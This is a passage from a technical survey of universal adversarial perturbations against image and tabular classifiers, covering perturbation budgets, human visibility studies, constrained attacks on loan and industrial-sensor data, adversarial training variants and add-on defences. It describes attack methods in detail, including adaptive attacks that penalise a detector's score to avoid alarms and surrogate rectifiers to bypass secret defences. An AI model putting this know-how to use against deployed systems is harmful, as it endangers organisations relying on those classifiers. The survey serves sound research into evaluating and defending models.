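The usual budget for universal perturbations goes back to the original 2016 experiments. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted patterns much smaller than the images, so they set limits of 10 in l-infinity norm and 2,000 in Euclidean norm, each about 4% of the average image's corresponding norm. They described the patterns as "quasi-imperceptible" and supported this with example pictures. They said their algorithm looks for a pattern within the limit, not the smallest possible one.

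The 2021 survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues describes 10/255 as a popular choice and cites several papers that used it. For images whose values run from 0 to 1, 10/255 is about 0.039, the same budget as 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Per-input research settled on other l-infinity budgets, and Scionis and colleagues list the standard ones as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary thresholds.

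Recent universal attacks use a range of budgets. *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that process several images at once, uses 12/255 because a larger budget made the pattern more visible but not much more successful. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) adds one pattern to every frame of a video and imposes a strict l-infinity limit "to keep it invisible".

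The convention has been useful, though its justification is thin. Many attacks used a budget of 10 on the same ImageNet networks, so researchers can compare their fooling rates directly. But at that budget, the best attacks now fool undefended networks almost every time, so fooling rates barely distinguish those networks. A minimal-norm score would still distinguish them.

### The case for l-infinity

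The l-infinity norm is easy to work with because projecting a perturbation into the budget only requires clipping each pixel's change to the limit. For a roughly linear model, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method also finds the most damaging perturbation in one step.

Another argument for the l-infinity norm is that it keeps the true label intact. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared pairs of handwritten digits from different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One pair, a 3 and a 7, differed in only 63 pixels and had a Euclidean distance of 4.86. Changing all 784 pixels of such an image by 0.2 gives a larger Euclidean distance, 5.6, though the digit would normally stay readable. The l-infinity distance is smaller for this change (0.2) than for the two different digits (1.0), as it should be. Goodfellow acknowledged that other examples can favour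 other norms.

Universal attacks give another reason to limit the l-infinity norm rather than visibility. A fixed pattern has the same norm whichever image it is added to, apart from trimming at pixel values of 0 and 255. Its visibility depends on the image, since noise that disappears in grass may stand out against a clear sky. Anyone setting a visibility limit would have to specify whether it applies to the average image or the worst one.

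### How visible a budget of 10 is

The objection to l-infinity is that it measures visibility poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that shifting a picture sideways by a pixel can change many pixel values a great deal, although hardly anyone would notice. Such changes lie far outside the usual budgets. Conversely, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some perturbations of 8/255 to small CIFAR-100 images changed what people saw as well as the model's prediction. In those cases, it is debatable whether the model made a mistake.

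In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed each of 330 people 50 photographs of birds and asked, for each photograph, whether an attacker had altered it. Participants mostly missed perturbations of 1/255, but they spotted those of 4/255 more often than not and those of 8/255 over 80% of the time. A budget of 10/255 is larger than any they tested, so it seems wrong to call it imperceptible to people who know what to look for.

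These figures may not apply directly to universal patterns, for two reasons. The participants had just seen examples of altered pictures and were searching for more, which makes detection easier than in normal use. The perturbations were also computed separately for each input. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), which uses universal patterns to protect photographs from AI editing, argues that such patterns are more prone to visible artefacts because they can't adapt to each picture. An observer who sees the same faint texture on every frame also has many chances to notice it.

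Whether people notice a perturbation depends on the circumstances as much as on the l-infinity budget. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts examined physical adversarial examples and voted on which were imperceptible. They accepted a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 at which the perturbation was noticeable in most of the bird pictures.

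Even computed measures of visibility don't follow the budget closely. One common measure, LPIPS, compares a neural network's responses to two images, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Zero means no measured difference:

- *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average of 0.067 for perturbations of 8/255, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image. It makes no claim that they are invisible.
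- *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has averages of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.
- *LAMP* reports only 0.021 for its universal patterns, despite a larger budget than the first two figures.

The comparison is rough because these papers use different images and perhaps different versions of LPIPS. A larger budget clearly means more distortion within one collection, but across attacks the pattern's shape seems to matter about as much as its largest pixel change.

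*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes limiting LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. But the behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither pixel norms nor distances based on a deep network's responses matched human perception. Until a better measure exists, it makes sense to keep using l-infinity to compare attacks and to test visibility separately with people.

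Visible perturbations are a particular problem for minimal-norm scores, which have no upper limit on ε. When Mummadi and colleagues attacked some of their defended CIFAR-10 networks, the smallest successful pattern completely hid the cat in their example, and they say that a person couldn't have classified the picture. Once perturbations are that large, a higher score is little evidence of better security.

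### When the inputs have rules of their own

People don't usually look at a bank's loan records or a water plant's sensor readings to see whether they seem normal. For such data, the l-infinity or Euclidean limit loses its original purpose of approximating what a person would notice, as *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) argues. The data must follow rules, though, and a simple check can reject a record that breaks one, however small the attacker's change.

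The 2025 paper *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* adds these rules to the universal threat model as constraints g(x) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function of the features. It looks for the pattern v with the smallest Euclidean norm such that, for every sample x in the attacker's set, x + v is misclassified and still obeys the rules. Its algorithm, CAPX, penalizes each broken rule and each sample that keeps its correct label. It alternates between adjusting the pattern and updating the penalties, which grow for any requirement still unmet.

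An attack counts as successful only if the label is wrong and the record still obeys the rules. On unseen samples, the success rates were:

| Data | Original 2016 method | ConAML (linear rules only) | CAPX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Network traffic | 4.4% | 10.3% | 58.3% |
| Medical-device traffic | 0.0% | 35.1% | 75.4% |
| Water treatment | 0.0% | 10.7% | 49.6% |
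| Water distribution | 0.0% | 1.1% | 12.2% |

The original method ignores the rules, so it may have changed many labels with records that the scoring then rejected. Its scores of zero therefore don't show that the classifiers resisted it. The paper also defines the problem as finding the smallest-norm perturbation that works, but it reports success rates. CAPX returns the pattern with the highest success rate it has found, and the experiments that vary the pattern's size use fixed Euclidean limits from 0.10 to 0.40.

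Rules can be harder to satisfy with a universal pattern than with a per-input one. Suppose a loan record lists income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. Adding 2,000 to the debt raises the ratio by 0.04 for someone who earns 50,000, but by 0.02 for someone who earns 100,000. A fixed pattern must add the same number to the ratio both times, so at least one record becomes inconsistent. A per-input attacker can calculate the right ratio for each applicant. This may partly explain why CAPX reached only 2.9% on loans, while the per-input version reached 45.2% or more.

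Some features can't be modified by the attacker. In attacks on network-intrusion detectors, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* multiplies each update by a mask that is zero for those features. The attack may then change only the remaining features, rather than every one as in an image attack that may change every pixel, and a Euclidean limit applies to those changes.

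An evaluator also has to know the rules. For the two water plants, *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* infers them from data by finding a weighted sum of the readings that stays near zero during normal operation. A perturbed reading passes if this sum is no more than one standard deviation above its normal average. The plants may obey physical laws that this test misses, in which case some attacks counted as successes would set off an alarm.

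## Training a model against shared perturbations

A universal attacker can do less harm than a per-input attacker, so a defender who expects only universal attacks can train a network for an easier task. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the defender perturbs images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The defender must choose which attacker to imitate, and that choice affects the network's accuracy, the computation needed for training, and how well the network resists per-input attacks.

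### The right objective and the affordable one

A defender who takes the universal threat model literally would look for the weights θ that minimise the universal risk:

min over θ of max over v in S of E[ L(x + v, y) ]

Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every image instead, and minimises

σ · ρ_adv + (1 − σ) · ρ_exp

where σ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the perturbed images. Since the universal risk never exceeds the adversarial risk, lowering ρ_adv also puts a lower ceiling on ρ_uni. But the ceiling can be far too high. In the earlier example of four numbers on a line, the adversarial risk was 100% and the universal risk only 50%. Ordinary adversarial training would treat that classifier as failing on every input, and would change it to resist combinations of shifts that no universal attacker can produce. In a real network, such changes usually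 cost accuracy.

Mummadi and colleagues note that when σ is below 1, the objective mixes an upper bound on the universal risk with a lower bound, so it is neither. They add that even when σ = 1, the objective is an upper bound only if the training attack finds nearly the worst perturbation for each image, which a search of four or five steps may not do.

Minimising the universal risk itself would require a lot of computation. The worst pattern depends on the weights, which change with every mini-batch, so the developer would need a new pattern each time. Mummadi and colleagues' test attack on ImageNet takes 20 steps with 10,000 images each, or 200,000 gradient calculations for one pattern. A five-step per-input attack on a mini-batch of 128 images takes 640. Using the test attack in training would take about 300 times as many gradient calculations for each of the roughly 2,000 mini-batches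 in one pass through their training set. Pérolat and colleagues rejected the idea as infeasible. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the test attack needs 3,200 gradient calculations per pattern, about six times as many as a four-step per-input attack on 128 images.

### One pattern per group

Shared adversarial training imitates the group attacker described earlier, whose risk lies between the universal and the adversarial risk. For each mini-batch of d images, the method works as follows:

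1. Split the mini-batch into d/s groups of s images, and give each group a random pattern within the budget.
2. Add each group's pattern to its images, compute the gradient of the loss for every image, and average the gradients within the group.
3. Move every value of the pattern by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the average, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
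5. Update the network's weights using both the perturbed images and the clean ones, weighted by σ and 1 − σ.

In the earlier example, three images have slopes of +3, +1 and −2 at one pixel value. Ordinary adversarial training raises that value in the first two images and lowers it in the third, while training against a shared perturbation raises it in all three.

With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups add almost no computation, because training still computes one gradient per image per step and the only extra work is averaging them. Mummadi and colleagues measured 189 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data for both methods. They also cap the loss, as in their test attack.

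### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues started from the undefended network, which had 93.25% accuracy. A universal perturbation had to be as large as 14.9 to raise its error rate to 75%. They trained the network for another 65 epochs, using groups of 1, 8 or 64 inputs, and tried nine training budgets and four values of σ for each group size.

With groups of 64, one network scored 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and another scored 44.1 with an accuracy of 89.9%. The second score is nearly three times that of the undefended network. Much of the improvement doesn't depend on sharing, though. Networks of similar accuracy compare as follows:

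| Ordinary training: accuracy | Score | Groups of 64: accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.2% | 28.1 | 92.1% | 29.6 |
| 91.5% | 32.9 | 91.6% | 38.1 |
| 89.7% | 38.1 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| 89.1% | 42.1 | 89.3% | 43.3 |
| 85.5% | 46.1 | 86.0% | 51.1 |
| 83.0% | 50.6 | 83.1% | 54.0 |

Sharing perturbations helps in every row, by 1 to 6 units. Mummadi and colleagues put the difference at about 5. They call ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations. At roughly 90% accuracy, it already achieves about four fifths of the gain over the undefended network.

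The individual scores are noisy. With groups of 64 and σ = 0.7, increasing the training budget from 10 to 14 raised the score from 36.1 to 44.1, while the same change at σ = 0.5 lowered it slightly. The score of 44.1 may be partly due to luck, though a neighbouring setting reached 43.3.

Training with one perturbation shared by each group of 8 images worked about as well as training with a separate perturbation for each image. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that perturbations shared by eight images keep much of the statistical signal of per-input ones. In preliminary tests, groups larger than 64 brought little further benefit.

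The ImageNet experiment used 200 classes and groups of 32. The undefended network had 77.57% accuracy and a score of 8.4. Shared training raised the score to 14.9 with almost no loss of accuracy (77.41%). It also reached a score of 25.64, which means the attacker needed a pattern three times as strong as for the undefended network, but accuracy fell by about 5 points to 72.74%.

On ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues claim an advantage for shared training over ordinary adversarial training only at accuracies between 67% and 74%. At about 75% accuracy the two methods scored nearly the same, with 20.2 for ordinary training and 19.7 for shared training. The results were also noisier than on CIFAR-10. In one series of ordinary training, raising the training budget from 6 to 10 lowered the score from 23.9 to 13.9, a bigger difference than most of those between the two methods.

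### Training on stored patterns

The earliest defence avoided recomputing patterns during training by making a few in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F, then trained it for five more passes over the data, adding a randomly chosen pattern to each image with probability one half. They scaled each pattern down to the smallest size that fooled the network on the image in question, because the network overfitted more to full-strength patterns.

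They then tested the retrained network fairly, by making a new pattern for its new weights. The fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. After they made ten more patterns for the improved network and trained it again, the rate rose to 80.0%, and no further round brought it below 76.2%. An attacker can make many more than ten patterns for one network.

The same thing can happen with per-input perturbations. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studies a network that stands in for a human reader of CT scans. It reports that repeatedly retraining the network on adversarial examples made for its previous version did not make it more robust.

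Sun and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2025 by fine-tuning six networks on ten stored patterns aimed at the attacker's target class, which they assumed the defender knew. The attacker's success rate fell from just under 80% to 22%, with no loss of clean accuracy. In the same comparison, ordinary adversarial training with untargeted attacks left the success rate at 46% and lowered accuracy by 17 points. TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy, cut the rate to 2% but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

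The defender in this comparison had at most 5% of the training images, so those figures are weak evidence of what full-scale training can do. Sun and colleagues also seem to have made the test patterns for the original networks and reused them on the repaired ones. Under Mummadi and colleagues' specification, the attacker would instead study the repaired network and make a new pattern for it, as in the test that left VGG-F with a fooling rate of 76.2%.

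### Remembering every earlier attack

Pérolat and colleagues treat training as a game between a "conman", who makes universal perturbations, and a classifier. They borrow a method called fictitious play, which dates from 1951, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to everything that the opponent has done so far. In round n, the conman looks for the pattern that maximises the average loss of all earlier classifiers:

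(1/n) · Σ L(fᵢ, v), for i = 0 to n − 1

The defender trains each new classifier to minimise its average loss on clean images and on images with any of the earlier patterns added. In the full version of the method, the defender keeps every classifier and picks one at random to classify an image. Keeping them all would need too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues train a single network to imitate the whole collection. They alternate between training this network for thousands of steps and making one new pattern against it, which they add to the earlier patterns.

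A pattern that fooled an early version of the network therefore stays in the training data, and the network keeps training to resist it. But the approximation averages over every past classifier's objective, and older patterns appear in more of these objectives, so they get more weight than newer ones. With nine stored patterns, the formula gives the clean images 36% of the weight, the oldest pattern 18% and the newest less than 1%, even though the newest best exploits the network's current weaknesses.

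Pérolat and colleagues used budgets of 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on ImageNet. They tested each network against a pattern it hadn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, fictitious play gave the highest accuracy under attack, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower than with normal training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack almost matched clean accuracy.

Pérolat and colleagues also report that ordinary adversarial training gave no robustness on CIFAR-10, and they blame the large budget. This is hard to reconcile with later results. Mummadi and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training with a budget of only 2 raised the score from 14.9 to 28.1, well above 16. The networks and attacks differed, but the result from Pérolat and colleagues looks like the outlier.

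When Mummadi and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10, stored patterns and fictitious play both gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than any version of adversarial training, including groups of 1. A pass took 3,118 seconds with stored patterns and 3,840 with fictitious play, compared with 189 with shared training.

The difference in speed probably comes more from the attack algorithm than from fictitious play. Mummadi and colleagues made the patterns for both older defences with the slow 2016 procedure, whereas Pérolat and colleagues had used gradient ascent. Their listed settings for CIFAR-10 give each round 10,000 training steps with 256 images and 20,000 attack steps with 100 images, so the attack adds less than 80% to the number of gradient calculations.

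Later authors have criticized shared training just as strongly. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues say it takes 20 times as long as normal training. But by the survey's own rule, under which an attack of N steps makes training take N + 1 times as long, the four steps used on CIFAR-10 should make it take about 5 times as long.

### A pattern that changes along with the network

Shafahi and colleagues found a cheaper way to keep the pattern up to date. A single training step barely changes the weights, so the pattern that was worst before the step should still be nearly the worst after it. Their method, universal adversarial training, keeps one pattern v throughout training and improves it a little with each mini-batch:

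1. Update the weights to lower the loss on the mini-batch with v added.
2. Update the pattern: v ← v + ε · sign(average gradient of the loss with respect to v).
3. Clip v to the budget and go on to the next mini-batch.

The step in line 2 is as large as the budget, so a single step moves a value from zero to its limit. Training takes twice as long as normal because the weights and the pattern each need a backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. A faster version gets both gradients from the same backward pass and updates the weights and the pattern together, which adds almost no computation to normal training.

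Shafahi and colleagues tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The per-image attack in the last column took 20 steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under universal attack | Under per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign of the gradient | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
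| Universal, Adam optimiser | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

Under the universal attack, a network given ordinary adversarial training with seven steps is nearly 6 points less accurate than one given universal training. The gap comes from its lower clean accuracy. It loses only about 1 point to the attack, while a network given universal training with the sign method loses nearly 2. So at this budget, a defender who assumes an ignorant attacker keeps more clean accuracy but gets no better protection against universal patterns.

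Saving computation matters most for large data sets. Shafahi and colleagues say that no ImageNet network could withstand per-input attacks at a budget of 10, whereas universal training at that budget was practical. This training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean images. ResNet-101, a larger network, went from 7.2% to 74.4% under attack.

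In a paper from about the same time, Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a pattern updated once per mini-batch could keep up with the network's changing weights. The AlexNet result gives that doubt some support, since the low-compute version, which updates the pattern less carefully, was nearly 14 points less accurate under attack.

### One pattern for each class

Another weakness of training against a single pattern is that the network gets little practice on classes whose accuracy the pattern doesn't lower. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with one pattern and found that it lowered accuracy on every class except "bird".

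The remedy is to keep one pattern for each class. Each training image receives the pattern for its true label, and the method updates the weights and all the patterns together, as in the version of universal training that needs less computation. Nobody could mount such an attack in practice, because the attacker would have to know each image's true label before choosing which pattern to add.

Class-wise training simulates an attacker who knows an input's label but not the input. The risk from this attacker, like the risk from the group attacker, lies between the universal and the adversarial risk. In the example of four numbers on a line, an attacker who knows only the label can cause errors on all four. With only two classes, the risk that class-wise training minimizes can therefore be as high as the one that ordinary adversarial training minimizes.

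With ten or more classes it worked well. Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of universal adversarial training, since the original code wasn't public, and compared the methods at a budget of 8. These results are for wide residual networks, and ImageNet-10 is a random choice of ten ImageNet classes:

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 96.2% | 20.2% |
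| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-wise | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary adversarial | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Universal | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-wise | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-10 | Normal | 97.6% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-10 | Universal | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-10 | Class-wise | 91.0% | 90.4% |

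On CIFAR-10, the class-wise network lost only a tenth of a point of accuracy under attack, and Benz and colleagues call it almost immune. The improvement was largest for classes that universal training had left vulnerable, such as cats, dogs and deer. Class-wise training didn't always improve accuracy on clean images. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, it was a fraction of a point less accurate than universal training on clean images from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

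No study directly compares class-wise and shared training. Benz and colleagues measure accuracy at a fixed budget of 8, while Mummadi and colleagues measure the smallest perturbation that raises the error rate to 75%. A network that loses almost no accuracy at a budget of 8 could still lose most of it at 20.

### What the network gives up against per-image attacks

All these methods train a network to resist an attacker who hasn't seen the input. Mummadi and colleagues tested their network against an attacker who has seen it. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or pedestrian. This is the street-scene test mentioned earlier, in which the attacker succeeds if 95% of the output's pixels match a chosen false scene.

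The quality of the network's output on clean images is its intersection over union: for each class, the overlap between the predicted and the true area divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The undefended network scored 49.3%. Mummadi and colleagues chose settings for ordinary and for shared training that each brought this down to about 45%, then searched for the smallest successful perturbations:

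| Attack | Undefended | Ordinary training | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, chosen scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, any wrong labels | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per image, chosen scene | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, shared training nearly doubled the score against universal patterns and roughly halved the score against per-image ones. A universal pattern of 111.7 is close to half the full range of a pixel value, while a per-image attacker needs a change of only 5.9. The universal pattern visibly contains parts of the false scene and obscures the real one.

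The experiment was small, with 16 test images and one false scene, and every figure is an upper bound that a better attack might lower. The two defences also differed in more than sharing. Ordinary training used a budget of 8, while shared training used 30 and gave more weight to the perturbed images. The comparison is a fair test of what a defender can gain by giving up 4 points of accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the larger budget may explain part of the higher universal scores. The budget is less likely to explain the weaker per-image result, since training with larger perturbations would normally improve it.

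The CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues support the trade-off at an equal budget. Under the per-image attack, their ordinary adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly, while their universally trained network classified 17.2% correctly. A defender who trains for the universal threat model is therefore relying on attackers being unable to compute a separate perturbation for each image. If they can, ordinary adversarial training is the better choice.

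### Can a universal pattern only add?

Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because a per-image attacker can weaken real structure as well as add false structure, while a universal attacker can only add false structure. Training against shared perturbations would then teach a network to ignore false structure but leave it vulnerable to attacks that weaken real structure.

If that is right, shared training should give some protection against per-image attacks, because those attacks also add structure, but less than ordinary training does. The results on both datasets fit this prediction. Under per-image attack on Cityscapes, the network with shared training scores 5.9, compared with about 3 for the undefended network and 11 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it scores 17.2%, between 0% for the undefended network and 45.8% for ordinary training.

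Other results are harder to explain this way. Shafahi and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the rule for updating the training pattern. Their accuracy against universal patterns was nearly the same, at 91.8% and 91.6%, but under the per-image attack one classified 17.2% of images correctly and the other 2.6%. If resistance to universal patterns were simply resistance to added structure, the two networks should have been about equally good at resisting the structure that a per-image attack adds.

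The groups on Cityscapes also contained only five images each, while a pattern at that resolution has more than 1.5 million values. An attacker who knows all five images could weaken a windowsill in one and a kerb in another, as long as the details lie in different places. Sharing a pattern among five images may therefore not prevent much erasing, which makes the larger training budget a more plausible cause of at least some of the difference.

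A universal pattern can erase some detail by reducing the contrast of any edge that tends to appear in the same place across images. Photographs taken from a car have much in common, with road at the bottom and sky at the top, and chest X-rays are even more alike. The pattern can't weaken a detail whose position varies from one image to the next.

The direct evidence is an illustration of one street scene, which Mummadi and colleagues offer only as a possible explanation. A proper test would split per-image perturbations into the part that weakens existing edges and the part that adds new ones, then check which part still fools a network trained against shared perturbations.

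### Stronger attacks on trained networks

A network can learn to resist the attack it trained against without becoming hard to fool. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, looked for this problem in earlier defences, including shared adversarial training, which Metzen had helped to develop. Their main tests used patches of 24 by 24 pixels on images of 64 by 64, with 200 classes. They varied how the attack began: from random colours, or from a piece cropped out of a real picture. They also tried a smoothed version of the attack and patches transferred from other networks:

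| Training | No attack | Random start | Start from a real picture | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Shared adversarial | 58% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Starting the attack from a real picture instead of a random start cut the accuracy of a model trained with universal adversarial training from 41% to 9%. An evaluator who used only random starts would have concluded that the training works.

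Meta adversarial training, Metzen and colleagues' method, stores 1,000 patches, whereas universal adversarial training stores one. Each patch has its own target class and step size, so that they don't all exploit the same weakness. For each training image, the method tries five patches, picks the most damaging, strengthens it in five steps and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the strengthened one. Universal adversarial training is roughly the special case with one patch, one step and a full move. The choice of starting point matters to the defender too, since worst-case accuracy fell from 53% to 23% when the stored patches started from random colours instead of real pictures.

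These figures are for patches and don't carry over to faint patterns with a budget of 8, but the warning about narrow testing still applies. Benz and colleagues describe one attack algorithm, which always starts from zero. Shafahi and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with gradient ascent, which is much like the attack used in training, and with the 2016 procedure, which was weaker and left accuracy at 93.3%.

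Better attacks have appeared since, and DM-UAP, the 2025 method that adjusts the model and the images while it fits the pattern, is an obvious one to test. But no published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use such methods to attack networks after shared, universal or class-wise training. The comparison by Sun and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only stored patterns, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. The scores of 44.1 on CIFAR-10 and 25.64 on ImageNet therefore still come from tests with the 2018 attacks.

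Formal proofs also leave the worst-case accuracy of such networks uncertain. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) could guarantee an accuracy on CIFAR-10, under any pattern with a budget of 8, of only 0.87% after universal training and 1.51% after class-wise training. These guarantees may be low because the proof technique is too crude for networks trained without proofs in mind, so they don't show that a successful attack exists. For class-wise training, worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the 1.51% that Xu and Singh proved and the 94.8% that Benz and colleagues measured.

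## Defences added to a finished model and attackers who know about them

Adversarial training requires retraining a network on a large set of images. Many organisations use a network that someone else trained and have only a few images of their own. They can instead put a filter in front of the network, run a second network beside it, or adjust its weights slightly. Researchers report good results for all three defences against universal perturbations, but most of these results come from perturbations made for the undefended network.

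### Old patterns and fresh patterns

Let f be the original classifier and F the whole system once the defence is in place. To test F with an old pattern, an evaluator finds the pattern v_old that does most damage to f, then adds it to the inputs of F. To test F with a fresh pattern, the evaluator runs the search against F itself. The damage from an old pattern never exceeds the universal risk of the defended system:

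E[ L(F(x + v_old), y) ] ≤ max over v in S of E[ L(F(x + v), y) ]

This holds because v_old is one of the patterns in S. The defence has failed if an old pattern still works, but even if it doesn't, a different pattern might. For example, a filter that recognises and removes one stored pattern would pass a test with that pattern, but a network can have many very different universal perturbations, and the filter would miss the others.

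An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the defended system. Under a strict reading, white-box access already makes this possible, because the model under attack is the whole system that turns images into decisions, including the weights of any filter used in that process.

When the defence includes an alarm, the attacker also has to avoid setting it off. If D(x) is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious images, the attacker can look for the pattern that maximises

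E[ L(f(x + v), y) − c · D(x + v) ]

where c sets how much avoiding detection matters.

### A network that corrects the image

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a "perturbation rectifying network" in front of the classifier and leave the classifier's own weights alone. The system handles each image as follows:

1. The rectifier produces a corrected copy of the image.
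2. The system subtracts the copy from the original, which leaves whatever the rectifier removed.
3. A detector breaks this difference down into coarse and fine wave patterns and decides whether the image was perturbed.
4. If so, the classifier labels the corrected copy. Otherwise it labels the original image.

Akhtar and colleagues trained the rectifier on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give each image the label it gives the clean version. For each of three ImageNet networks, they used the 2016 algorithm to make 25 patterns with an l-infinity norm of 10. Every pattern fooled its network on at least 80% of images, and no two were alike. They used 20 for training and kept five for testing. Because the algorithm was slow, they expanded the 20 to 250 by adding together random amounts of existing patterns until the largest value reached 10.

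Their main measure, the defence rate, is the system's accuracy on a test set divided by the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Only half of the test images were perturbed, which makes the scores look better than they are. GoogLeNet with no defence would have scored about 62%. If the system did no better than the bare classifier on the clean half, the scores imply a minimum for the perturbed half:

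| Network | Detector accuracy | Defence rate | Perturbed images only, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 98.5% | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| CaffeNet | 97.8% | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| VGG-F | 98.6% | 92.2% | 84.4% |

These results are still strong, and the defender hadn't seen the test patterns before. But the attacker made all the patterns for the bare classifier, knowing everything about it and nothing about the rectifier or the detector.

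Akhtar and colleagues say that the defender can keep both parts secret to prevent counter-attacks. In a footnote, they concede that an attacker who has the rectifier can compute gradients through it and the classifier together, and that the combined network may then fall to stronger attacks. They argue that stronger perturbations are easier to detect, but they report no test of this.

One of their own results gives some reason for doubt, because the GoogLeNet detector's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.3% when they trained it on patterns with a limited Euclidean norm and tested it on l-infinity patterns. They attribute this to the lower Euclidean norm of GoogLeNet's l-infinity patterns, about 2,400 against 2,850 for the other two networks. Some effective patterns are therefore hard to detect even when nobody designed them to avoid detection.

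Keeping the rectifier secret may also protect it less than it seems to. The training method is public, so an attacker could train their own rectifier and use it as a surrogate. Rectifiers trained on patterns made for one network also corrected much of the damage from patterns made for another, with defence rates of 74% to 95%. Different rectifiers therefore seem to learn similar corrections, so a pattern that gets past one may well get past another.

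*Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports a statistical test that outperforms the detector by Akhtar and colleagues and runs at least 100 times faster.

### A second network that is wrong on purpose

*TwinNet* (Ruan and Dai, 2018) detects perturbed images by comparing the outputs of two networks. The second network, a "shadow classifier", shares the original network's early layers but has its own final layers, trained to make particular mistakes. If a universal perturbation makes the original network label a cat as "sock", the shadow classifier learns to label both the perturbed and the clean cat as "sock". The two networks then give different labels to clean images and the same label to perturbed ones.

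The system measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, and rejects the image if the cosine is above 0.45. (The printed rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but the explanation makes the direction clear.)

Across six ImageNet networks, TwinNet caught 72.7% of perturbed images and wrongly rejected 6.2% of clean ones. The attacks used patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published, one for each network, with a budget of 10. According to a figure caption for GoogLeNet, the attacker used the same pattern that the defender had used in training. This attacker is weaker than the one Akhtar and colleagues tested, whose patterns were new to the defender.

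Ruan and Dai also attacked GoogLeNet with the patterns made for the other five networks. TwinNet caught 70.3% of these images on average, but only 58.8% when the pattern was made for VGG-F. They call the system "practically immune" to such attacks, which is too generous because it missed about 30% of the images on average.

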